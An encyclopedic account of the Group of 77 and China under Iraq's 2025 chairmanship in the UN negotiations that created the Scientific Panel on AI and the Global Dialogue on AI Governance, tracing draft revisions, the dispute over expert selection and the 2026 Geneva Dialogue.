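# Iraq's 2025 Chairmanship of the Group of 77 and China and the UN Resolution on the AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

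## What was negotiated in 2025, and who spoke for the Group of 77 and China?

The Group of 77 and China (the Group) is the largest bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Its 134 members negotiate jointly, and each year one of them chairs the bloc and speaks for it. Iraq held the chair in 2025, when the General Assembly worked out the rules for two new UN bodies on artificial intelligence (AI). One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel), 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity and report once a year. The other is the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments with companies, academics and civil society. The Assembly adopted the rules as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. During the talks, Iraq's delegation read out the Group's statements, while Kenyan diplomats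 negotiated on the Group's behalf.

### The Group and its chair

Seventy-seven countries founded the bloc on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. The Group of 77 says it kept the number for its historic significance as its membership grew. China acts with the bloc but does not regard itself as a member, so joint statements use the name "Group of 77 and China". Together these countries make up more than two-thirds of the General Assembly, so a text they reject as a bloc is unlikely to pass there.

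The Group works through chapters in cities that host UN bodies, including Geneva, Nairobi, Paris, Rome and Vienna. Each chapter has a chair who coordinates its work and speaks for it, and there is no single worldwide president. The New York chair speaks for the Group on General Assembly business. That post rotates among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Uganda held it in 2024, Iraq in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026.

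Iraq's candidacy went first to the UN's Asia-Pacific Group. The Group of 77 then elected Iraq at its annual meeting in New York on 27 September 2024. In *Deputy Prime Minister and Foreign Minister Fuad Hussein Arrives in New York*, Iraq's Foreign Ministry called the result a remarkable diplomatic achievement. Hussein took over the chairmanship from Uganda on 13 January 2025. His speech that day, *Statement Delivered by H.E. Dr. Fuad Hussein* (2025), listed nine priorities, from the Sustainable Development Goals to debt and climate change. He mentioned AI under the eighth, technology transfer, as a means to development. The first consultation on the Panel and the Dialogue took place four days later.

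Lukman Al-Faily, Iraq's ambassador to the UN, handed the chair to Uruguay on 14 January 2026. In *Statement Delivered by H.E. Ambassador Lukman Al-Faily* (2026), he noted that Iraq had never chaired the Group before in the Group's sixty years. He also mentioned AI, as one item in a list that included the year's conferences on development finance and social development, and the reform of the international financial system.

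### What the Global Digital Compact had settled

Governments had already agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future of 22 September 2024. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, reproduces the relevant paragraphs in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. The Panel was to sit within the UN, cover several disciplines, have "balanced geographic representation" and use evidence to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. The Dialogue was to involve "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" and meet alongside existing UN conferences.

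Governments left the rest to a later negotiation on "terms of reference and modalities". They had not agreed how many experts would sit on the Panel, who would choose them, how long they would serve, who would chair the Dialogue, or whether it would end in a text negotiated by states. The 2025 talks were therefore about the design of the two bodies, and a delegation with doubts about either had to pursue them through details such as these. The Compact also scheduled a high-level review for the Assembly's eighty-second session, in 2027–28.

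The Compact required the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. On 8 November 2024, Assembly President Philémon Yang chose the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor José Gómez Hernández and Maritza Chan Valverde. They chaired the meetings and wrote the drafts. Costa Rica belongs to the Group, but Chan Valverde ran the process for the whole Assembly and did not negotiate on the Group's behalf. In their first joint letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024) invited all member states to give their initial views in the Trusteeship Council Chamber on 17 January.

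### From the first consultation to the final draft

Most of the dates below come from the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, the web page for the process.

| Date (2025) | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 January | First informal consultation with member states |
| 18–19 February | Consultation with stakeholders, then a second with member states |
| 28 February | Elements paper, an outline of the proposed design |
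| 14 March | Third consultation with member states, on the elements paper |
| 19 March | Zero draft, the first full draft resolution |
| 1 April – 12 May | Five readings of the zero draft |
| 15 May | Rev1, the first revised draft, with three readings from 20 to 28 May |
| 4 June | Rev2, with one consultation on 11 June |
| 24 June | Rev3 |
| 17 July | Rev4, under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day |
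| 1 August | Rev5 |
| 26 August | Adoption of draft A/79/L.118 as resolution 79/325 |

The co-facilitators presented the elements paper, which the United Nations (2025) published on 28 February, as a "structured overview" to guide the talks, not necessarily as wording for a resolution. States discussed the paper, and the zero draft followed only five days later. Line-by-line work then continued through April and May. Outside groups could send written submissions only from 1 to 21 February, and the calendar shows no session for them after a briefing on 2 April.

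It shows no meeting with member states after 11 June either, although three more revisions followed. The Group rejected Rev2 that month, and the hardest bargaining probably moved outside formal meetings. Kenya's ambassador later recalled, without giving dates, that fellow ambassadors had repeatedly stepped in to break stalemates.

### The silence procedure of 17–18 July

A silence procedure lets the chairs close a text without another meeting. They circulate it with a deadline, and it counts as agreed unless a state objects in time. On 4 June, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent Rev2 with "bridging proposals" on the areas of divergence and announced a silence procedure "shortly thereafter". Six weeks later, on 17 July, they circulated Rev4 as the "final draft" and gave delegations until 1 p.m. the following day to object.

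Another draft, Rev5, followed Rev4 before the resolution was adopted. Its date of 1 August comes from a weak source, *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a blog post that copies the UN's list of documents, but it fits the order of events. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, compares Rev4 with the adopted resolution and finds a substantial change in paragraph 8, on what should follow from the Dialogue. Rev4 had governments negotiating a "declaration", while the final text has the Dialogue's co-chairs hold consultations on "common understandings".

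If the silence had held, Rev4 would normally have gone to the Assembly unchanged. The change suggests that at least one delegation objected, or that the co-facilitators learned that one was about to. The public record does not show whether any state formally broke the silence, or which one. The Group seems an unlikely source of the new paragraph 8, though the evidence is slight. It had named "a clear outcome for the dialogue" among its aims, and the new paragraph ran counter to that. The Group may still have objected to something else in Rev4.

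### Adoption without a vote

The President of the General Assembly submitted the text as draft A/79/L.118, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the draft (2025). The United States has been wrongly credited with sponsoring it. The United States sponsored a different AI resolution, 78/265 of 21 March 2024, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems for sustainable development. The two are easy to mix up because the Assembly recalls the earlier resolution in the preamble of the later one.

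On 26 August the Assembly adopted the draft without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the resolution (2025). Kenyan newspapers wrote that all 193 member states had agreed unanimously, which slightly overstates the result, since adoption without a vote means that no delegation asked for one. The United States did ask for a vote that morning on another text, about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could have done the same with the AI resolution but did not. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from Paraguay and the United States.

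### What the Assembly adopted

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. The Panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, which can inform governments' choices but not prescribe them. It presents the report at the Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. Both bodies are meant to inform the UN's capacity-building work, which helps countries that lack the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. The Assembly provided no new budget, so the Secretariat supports both bodies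 "within existing resources", and donors may contribute voluntarily. At the high-level review, the Assembly may decide whether these arrangements continue.

All of this concerns only civilian AI, and successive drafts applied that limit more broadly. In Rev2, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the co-facilitators described only the Compact's commitments as belonging to "the non-military domain". In Rev3, which the United Nations (2025) published three weeks later, they applied the limit to the resolution itself. In Rev4, also from the United Nations (2025), they extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that version. Although the clause is in the preamble and not among the numbered decisions, it leaves the Panel little room to assess subjects such as autonomous weapons.

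### Iraq's statements and Kenya's negotiators

Iraq's delegation spoke for the Group at each of the first three consultations. In the opening statement, on 17 January, the Group of 77 (2025) emphasized the digital divide and asked that the Dialogue keep "a strong intergovernmental foundation". It made further statements on 19 February (Group of 77, 2025) and, in response to the elements paper, on 14 March (Group of 77, 2025). Iraq spoke for the Group again at the adoption in August and at the Dialogue's launch meeting in September. These statements set out the position of the whole bloc, so they are poor evidence of what Iraq itself wanted from the Panel or the Dialogue.

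Kenya's mission in New York handled the negotiation itself. The best evidence is Iraq's speech at the adoption, in which its delegate, speaking for the Group, thanked Kenya for "exemplary representation of the Group throughout the eight-month negotiation process" (Group of 77, 2025). Iraq had little reason to credit Kenya for work Iraq had done. The Group's chair often hands a single negotiation to another member's mission because no one delegation can staff them all.

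In the Kenyan press, Philip Mwaniki's *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (2025) identified Tony Oweke of the Kenyan mission as the Group's lead negotiator. Claire Wanja of the broadcaster KBC, in *Kenya leads Global South to historic UN Consensus on AI Governance*, described him as an economic adviser and quoted his ambassador, Ekitela Lokaale, on "the trust the G77 placed in us". Both reports quote Kenyan officials at length and praise the Kenyan government, so they need some discounting. Wanja credited President William Ruto's "decisive leadership". Mwaniki wrote that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had noted Kenya's contributions, but the statement his spokesman issued that day, *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*, does not mention Kenya. Neither journalist named a clause Kenya drafted or a compromise it brokered.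 It is well established that Kenya led for the Group, but not how much of the final consensus was its doing.

Another Kenyan report has caused confusion about who chaired the Group. In July 2025, while the AI talks were still under way, Brenda Socky wrote in *Kenya assumes leadership of G77+China under Namwamba* (2025) that the former minister Ababu Namwamba now led all 134 countries. He had become chair only of the Nairobi chapter, as Nairobi Leo, another Kenyan outlet, reported at the time. That chapter deals with the UN's environment and human settlements programmes, which are based in the city, and the Group of 77's website lists a separate chair for it. Socky's article also identifies the outgoing chair as Egypt's ambassador, but Iraq held the New York post until January 2026. Kenya also chaired the Vienna chapter in 2025, under its ambassador Maurice Makoloo, as the Group of 77's *Handover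 Ceremony 2025* records. Neither post gave Kenya its part in the AI talks, which its New York mission had been conducting for months before Namwamba took office.

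## Who should choose the members of the Scientific Panel?

The Global Digital Compact had left open who would choose the Panel's members. The Group wanted states to have seats within the Panel's structure and elect its leadership, but developed countries resisted. The Group got a much smaller concession, a clause asking the Secretary-General to consider candidates put forward by governments.

### The Group's proposal

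On 19 February the Group of 77 asked for "a governance model akin to the IPCC" (the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research). Government representatives would form a plenary, and states would elect a bureau with a fair spread of regions. Below them would be a steering committee and working groups, whose independent contributors would be nominated and reviewed as they are at the IPCC. When the Group set out its structure again on 14 March, it dropped the steering committee and now asked for equitable geographical representation "at all levels".

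Tony Oweke, the Group's lead negotiator, later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he describes how the IPCC divides work between governments and scientists. Governments help to define the questions, decide the rules of procedure in the plenary, review draft reports and approve the summaries for policymakers. Scientists assess the evidence and write the reports.

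The Group said it copied this to achieve "a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility". Oweke explains that if governments interfere too much, nobody trusts the science, but if scientists work in complete isolation, policymakers may find the results irrelevant. The Group's solution was to give governments and scientists separate tiers with defined roles.

In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the co-facilitators proposed a Panel made up only of independent experts, with open nominations "overseen by a selection committee". They did not say who would sit on the committee. The Group replied that it "strongly rejects" the idea. It saw nothing for a committee to do, since states would elect the bureau and scientists would qualify under agreed criteria. But someone would still have had to apply the criteria, presumably the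 elected bureau, as at the IPCC. Governments would then have elected the people who chose the scientists.

More importantly, neither of the Group's statements specified whether the plenary would approve the Panel's reports, which is the power that gives governments most influence over the IPCC. The Group also wanted annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, according to Oweke, partly because drafts go through such extensive review. A plenary could hardly have approved quarterly digests in the same way.

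### From two committees to an open call

In the zero draft of 19 March, the co-facilitators dropped the selection committee and divided the Panel in two. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, according to clauses reproduced in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments on the draft. The experts would hold most of the power. As CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) sets out, they would oversee all the Panel's outputs, define its research areas and appoint the chairs of its working groups. The advisers would only "contribute".

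Even there, the Group would probably have had less than its share. The Assembly was to divide the 40 seats equally among the UN's five regional groups, eight to each. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, the three regional groups made up mostly of developing countries, would have held 24 seats, or 60%, while the Group's 134 members make up about 69% of the UN's 193.

The gap between individual regions was wider. With eight seats each, Africa would have had one seat for every 6.75 of its 54 states, and Eastern Europe one for every 2.9 of its 23. An Eastern European state would have had about 2.3 times as much representation as an African one. If the Assembly had divided the seats in proportion to the number of states, Africa would have received 11 and Eastern Europe five.

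Rev1, on 15 May, came closest to what the Group had asked for. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the co-facilitators proposed a single Panel of 40 experts and a new "Plenary on AI". The Plenary, a subsidiary body of the Assembly, would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give the Panel input, though CADE lists no power to approve reports. An Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would choose the experts. The Plenary would elect ten of the committee's members from candidates nominated by states, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. The draft gave the Group the plenary it wanted but kept the kind of committee it had rejected, with states controlling only half of the seats.

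Three weeks later, Rev2 removed both bodies, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. With 40 names for 40 seats, states could accept or refuse the list but could not choose between candidates.

This pleased neither side. Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and technology, had welcomed the appointment committee. Its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called Rev2 "more state-centric" and reported that the Group could not support the draft either. That description is only partly right, because although the Assembly would make the appointments and the text explicitly provided for nominations by states, states had lost the Plenary and their ten elected seats on the committee, and the Secretary-General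 had gained control of the list.

The basic procedure did not change again. Delegations spent the rest of the summer working on its conditions, all of which were in the third paragraph.

| Condition in paragraph 3 | Rev2 | Rev3 | Rev4 | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Due consideration" for states' nominations | Yes, along with other nominations | Yes, along with other nominations | No | Yes, with no mention of other nominations |
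| Account taken of candidacies from developing countries | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit of two members per nationality | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limit of two members per affiliation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bar on UN employees | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the United Nations drafts, Rev2 had the fewest conditions. In Rev3, the co-facilitators also dropped the word "closed", although the list still had exactly 40 names. Rev4 was the worst version for the Group on this point because it replaced states' nominations with a promise to take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development.

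The Assembly adopted both. The final wording, in the United Nations text of the resolution, is even slightly better for governments than Rev2, because it singles out only their nominations.

The nominations clause disappeared on 17 July and was back by 26 August. Its removal is a plausible reason for the Group's objection to Rev4. At the adoption, Iraq listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among the points the Group of 77 had emphasized throughout. No public document shows who asked for the clause to be restored.

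### The argument over independence

Oweke recalls that the panel's independence from governments was contentious. He says the Group wanted only a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, plus a bigger part in nominating experts, while the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke was a party to the dispute, and "tenuous" understates the role of governments in a plan where they would have formed the plenary and elected the bureau. The word better describes the Plenary in Rev1.

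The European Union made independence its priority. In the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the adoption debate, Denmark says on the EU's behalf that the bloc had sought the Panel's scientific independence "since the beginning". In a 2026 statement to the Panel's co-chairs, the EU described the members as serving "independently of any government, company, or institution". Britain's delegate said more bluntly in August that the limit of two members per nationality created no "country slots" and gave no delegation a role in designating members. Global Partners Digital objected that selection by states alone would be less transparent and would exclude everyone else.

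Researchers associated with Oxford took a position between the two camps. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted an expert committee whose members had no direct ties to government or industry, but also a council of 40 states, elected by the Assembly, to approve the Secretary-General's list of experts and the final annual report. A state that disagreed with a passage could add a footnote, and two-thirds of the council could change the text. Morse and her co-authors thought governments would take more notice of a report they had approved. They chose a two-thirds rule instead of the IPCC's consensus rule because getting every government to agree would take too long for an annual report.

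Their proposal weakens the case against any formal role for governments, since it treats the scientists' independence and the approval of their report as separate questions. Morse and her co-authors also specified what the council could do and how many votes it would need, whereas the Group's public statements described the plenary's membership but did not clearly define its powers.

Iran argued for much more state control. Its delegate told the Assembly that the selection of members must remain "firmly under the authority of member states" for the Panel to have geographical balance and legitimacy. According to the United Nations transcript, Iran also regretted that negotiators had "largely disregarded" the priorities in a letter from the Group, including a plenary and a central role for states in nominations. Rahimi-Midani (2025) replied in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions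 Linger* that such positions undermine the independence the Panel was meant to protect.

That criticism is fair to make of Iran, but less so of the Group. In March, the Group asked for independent scientists chosen through a "merit-based" process. It answered the charge of political control by saying that governments and scientists would work in different parts of the Panel. By August, Iraq was asking for participation in nominations and for continuity "under a strong intergovernmental framework", and it no longer mentioned a plenary or an elected bureau.

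Governments agreed more easily on independence from technology companies, but Oweke notes that four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology firms. Morse and her co-authors proposed a ban on industry ties that would have kept all four off the expert committee, although their proposal allowed a few people from industry in the working groups. The resolution only requires candidates to disclose their interests and to keep doing so once appointed.

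### Is the Panel modelled on the IPCC?

When Guterres announced his candidates, Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* reported that the Panel aims to be to AI what the IPCC is to global warming. This is a reasonable description of the ambition, since both bodies assess existing research and leave policy to governments, and the Panel may set up working groups as the IPCC does.

The Panel is structured differently from the IPCC, though. It has no plenary, and its members elect their own co-chairs and vice-chairs, a choice the Group had wanted to give to states. Under the resolution, the co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", but governments have no power to approve the report. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, and says it is unclear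 whether the Panel's reports will face similar filtering. The resolution does not provide for this, although governments could still apply pressure informally.

Because the Panel has no plenary, it also lacks rules for its work. At the IPCC, governments decide how authors handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and settle disagreements. The Panel must decide this itself, which Oweke blames on governments that could not agree on principles and adopted "a vague resolution out of political expediency". Britain urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Tucker and his co-authors were still asking for such a method in July 2026, after the Panel's preliminary report. The Panel is therefore freer from governments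 than the IPCC, but it is harder for outsiders to judge how it uses that freedom.

### The 40 members and the vote

The Secretary-General's open call ran until 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) repeated the promise of "due consideration" for states' nominations, but required every candidate to apply individually, including those backed by a government. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them. The Group had rejected a selection committee, but these three bodies did much of what such a committee would have done, and states had not elected anyone to do it.

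Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and the Assembly appointed them eight days later. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The table compares the number of members from each region, counted by nationality from the United Nations' *Panel Members*, with the number of seats the region would have had on the zero draft's Advisory Committee.

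| Regional group | UN member states | Advisory seats in the zero draft | Panel members, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 8 | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 8 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 8 | 15 |

The last group includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. It has 15% of the UN's members and 37.5% of the Panel's. Nineteen of the Panel's 40 members, just under half, come from countries in the Group of 77 and China, which makes up 69% of UN membership. Without the two Chinese members, the number is 17. Neither Iraq nor Kenya has a national on the Panel.

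If the Group wanted the Panel to draw on institutions in developing countries, counting members by nationality also somewhat overstates how far it succeeded. At least seven of the 19 hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, including the members from Senegal, Egypt, Nigeria and Iran. Many developing countries lose researchers this way, and someone who has worked abroad may still know the problems at home very well.

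The limits on nationality and affiliation had some effect. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have the maximum of two. Princeton and ETH Zurich also have two members each.

The Assembly approved the list, which includes two Americans, by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The US delegate objected to the Panel itself, calling it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In August, the US government had described the Panel as a non-binding, independent scientific process.

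Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, an employee of the state-owned bank Sberbank whom Ukraine described as Russia's nominee. It supported the Panel as a whole but could not vote on one name separately, so dropping the word "closed" from Rev2 had made no practical difference. Ukraine's description of the member also suggests that governments' nominations carried some weight, though one case is not enough to tell how much.

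The other two dissenters were members of the Group. Paraguay voted against the list and Tunisia abstained, and the United Nations summary of the meeting gives no explanation from either. Uruguay, by then the Group's chair, supported the list on behalf of the whole bloc and regretted the call for a vote. The Group credited the Secretary-General with trying to secure broad geographical representation. It again asked for a transparent and merit-based selection, but did not mention a plenary or electing the Panel's leadership.

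## What should the Global Dialogue produce, and who should lead it?

The Group wanted the Dialogue to have two tracks, one for governments to discuss policy and another for companies, academics and civil society to give advice. This was similar to its plan for the Panel, which would have put governments and scientists in separate tiers. The Group also wanted the Dialogue to produce results that governments could use. The Assembly did not create the tracks, and it put off the question of results until 2027.

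### The two-track proposal

Iraq presented the plan on 19 February 2025. The Group of 77 wanted an intergovernmental track for "regulatory approaches, voluntary commitments, and governance standard-setting", and a multi-stakeholder track for "technical and ethical discussions". The Dialogue would lead to policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks and mechanisms for cooperation between countries. The Group did not explain what a shared framework would contain or whether countries would have to follow it. Its reference to voluntary commitments suggests it was not thinking of a treaty.

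Nine days later, in the United Nations elements paper, the co-facilitators accepted the idea of two tracks but wanted them "connected". They also proposed non-binding outputs. On 14 March, the Group of 77 objected to connecting the tracks and to three other parts of the design.

It rejected "connected" tracks because governments and other participants have "different roles and responsibilities". It said that governments should lead on policy and the others should provide technical and ethical insights. It also said that there might be occasional links between the tracks, but that states had yet to discuss them. Under paragraph 5 of the final UN resolution, the Dialogue consists of a single multi-stakeholder plenary instead of tracks. The plenary includes a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. Governments still run the Dialogue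 in practice, because the co-chairs choose the main topics and all four co-chairs so far have been UN ambassadors.

The Group also objected to merging the Dialogue with other meetings. The co-facilitators had suggested building links with the UN's other AI work "with a view to combining existing meetings and fora". The Group feared that this would reduce the Dialogue to "a coordination mechanism" and let other UN initiatives constrain it. In February the Group had favoured "aligning with key UN meetings", but that probably referred only to timing. The Group largely won this argument. The co-facilitators left the phrase about combining meetings out of the zero draft, as the clauses reproduced by the ICC show. The Dialogue is now a separate meeting, held alongside a larger UN event.

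The Group argued that a yearly Dialogue needed continuity, and that moving it each year could make it harder for developing countries to take part. It did not name a preferred city. A small country can cover meetings in one city with the diplomats it already has there, but a second city means travel costs or a second team. The co-facilitators removed the rotation between Geneva and New York from Rev2, according to CADE, although they still planned the first meeting for Geneva and the second for New York. They restored the rotation in Rev3, and the Assembly kept it. The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel but does not require anyone to.

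The Group gave no public reason for its last objection, which was to a high-level review of the Dialogue. It may have worried that an early review would let opponents close the Dialogue before it had proved useful. The co-facilitators had written in the elements paper that the structure "may be reviewed", but by Rev2 the wording in the draft had become "shall be reviewed".

The final "may", in paragraph 12, dates from Rev3. It is weaker than Rev2's wording because it doesn't require the Assembly to act, but it also states openly that the arrangements might not continue. The resolution does not say what happens to them if the Assembly makes no decision.

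### Objections to state-led talks

Business groups also opposed separate tracks for governments and other stakeholders. In its comments on the zero draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) warned that the phrase "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform" might suggest two separate discussions, contrary to the spirit of the Global Digital Compact. It proposed returning to the Compact's wording, "governments and all relevant stakeholders", and the co-facilitators had made that change by Rev2. The change is weak evidence of business influence, since every government had already accepted the phrase in 2024. The ICC also wanted non-binding outcomes, so that participants could share experience without being "drawn into negotiations over wording of text".

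Global Partners Digital was more concerned about who would hold power in the Dialogue. In June 2025, it complained that Rev2 had cut the role of non-governmental participants to a single plenary segment. It wanted neither states nor companies to dominate, and asked that the Dialogue "stay away from purely state negotiated outcomes".

Before either organization published these comments, the Group had already made an argument about different responsibilities that partly answers both. Only governments can pass laws or commit their countries to anything. Large companies can also send far more people to a meeting than a small UN mission can, so an open format does not make participation equal.

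The argument is weaker as a reason for dividing up subjects, because regulating AI involves many technical and ethical questions. Under the Group's plan, a human rights organization could have discussed the ethics of facial recognition in one track while governments discussed the rules for it in the other. Whether the organization's views reached those governments would have depended on the links between the tracks, which the Group had left to be decided later.

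### From a declaration to "common understandings"

Paragraph 8 of the resolution covers what should follow from the Dialogue. The co-facilitators rewrote this clause in every draft up to Rev4, and it changed again before adoption.

| Text | Result | Who would lead the talks | What states would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Co-chairs' summary | No talks | Nothing further |
| Rev1 | Declaration adopted by the General Assembly | Co-chairs of the Dialogue | Agree on a text when the Dialogue meets in New York |
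| Rev2 | "Substantive chapter" in the high-level review | Not specified | Deal with AI governance within the review |
| Rev3 | Separate resolution on AI governance | Two new co-facilitators | Adopt the resolution before the review |
| Rev4 | Declaration that other participants could endorse | Co-facilitators of the review | Negotiate the declaration as an input to the review |
| Resolution | "Common understandings" on priority areas | Co-chairs of the second Dialogue | Hold consultations to reach them, as an input to the review |

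None of these would have created binding law on AI. General Assembly resolutions and declarations are normally recommendations to states, so the drafts would have committed governments to a negotiation, and any resulting text would have had only political weight.

Rev1 was closest to the regular recommendations the Group wanted. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the co-chairs would have prepared a declaration whenever the Dialogue met in New York. Rev2 required no separate text.

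Rev3 of the United Nations draft contained the firmest demand, since it specified both a resolution and a deadline for adopting it. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) reports that this proved contentious but does not identify the states that objected.

Rev4 still called for "intergovernmental negotiations" but no longer required the Assembly to adopt the resulting declaration. It also opened the declaration "to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders". Companies and civil society groups could therefore have endorsed a text that only governments had negotiated, which would probably not have satisfied Global Partners Digital.

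States could meet the final version's requirement with a short list of topics, but they are still supposed to "agree". That goes further than the summary, which the co-chairs write on their own authority. The consultations are also intergovernmental, and other participants can only make "contributions". For this one task, the Group got something close to the government track it had asked for, although with a much vaguer result.

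### The launch and the preparations for Geneva

UN member states launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, during the General Assembly's high-level week, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. The launch was an informal meeting, and the first full Dialogue followed in July 2026. Speaking for the Group of 77, Iraq asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" alongside its requests on financing. It welcomed a platform that brought governments together with academia, companies and civil society, and did not mention separate tracks.

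The Group of 77 still wanted governments to lead the Dialogue. On 13 January 2026, the day before Iraq handed over the chair, it repeated almost word for word its opening request from a year earlier for an intergovernmental foundation that would make states' priorities central to the outcomes.

Under Uruguay's chairmanship, the Group of 77's requests became more practical. On 8 April, it asked the Dialogue's co-chairs for 2026, UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, to give the governmental segment more time and not to split it in two. It thanked them for trying to avoid simultaneous sessions, which small delegations cannot cover, and asked what progress they had made on travel support. It also wanted the programme to include AI's effects on the environment and jobs, and the effect of unilateral coercive measures, the UN's usual term for sanctions that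 countries impose on their own.

The Group got part of this. The co-chairs' draft programme, published by the UN, allotted one hour to the governmental segment on the first morning. The timetable reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* allotted it two hours, followed by an hour for other participants. But if every delegation in Geneva had spoken in those two hours, each would have had about 44 seconds.

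The final timetable also had discussions of AI's opportunities and of how to bridge AI divides running at the same time on the first afternoon. A government with one delegate in Geneva had to choose between them, even though the Group considered both subjects central to development.

By May, the Group of 77 had also taken a firmer position on regulation. In 2025 it had listed voluntary commitments as a subject for its government track. It now said that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", and that states must remain "at the core of decision-making". It did not propose any particular binding rule.

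### The Geneva Dialogue

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* also gives 163 countries, with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. Other counts of participants range from 2,200, in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, to more than 4,200, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Some of these counts may include people who registered but did not attend.

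Speaking for the Group of 77, Uruguay put much less emphasis on rules than the 2025 proposals had. It asked for the Dialogue to arrange partnerships, identify opportunities for technical cooperation and give countries better access to UN expertise. Member states would provide "political direction" and "remain at the centre", but the Group did not call for shared governance frameworks or a negotiated text. It said success should be judged by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships.

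The Group may have changed its priorities or only adapted to the format it got. A two-day meeting with no negotiated outcome can connect governments with donors more easily than it can produce a common regulatory framework.

EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the Group's statement. Uruguay, the Group's chair, took a different line in its national statement, which called for AI grounded in international human rights law. EJIL: Talk! concluded that human rights divided the participants, and that access to AI was the shared theme most likely to lead to commitments.

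The co-chairs were more optimistic. They released an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, as long as countries build capacity as well as gaining access
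- the need for investment and cooperation to narrow the divides in computing power, data and skills
- respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation that includes non-governmental participants, with the UN as a place to convene it

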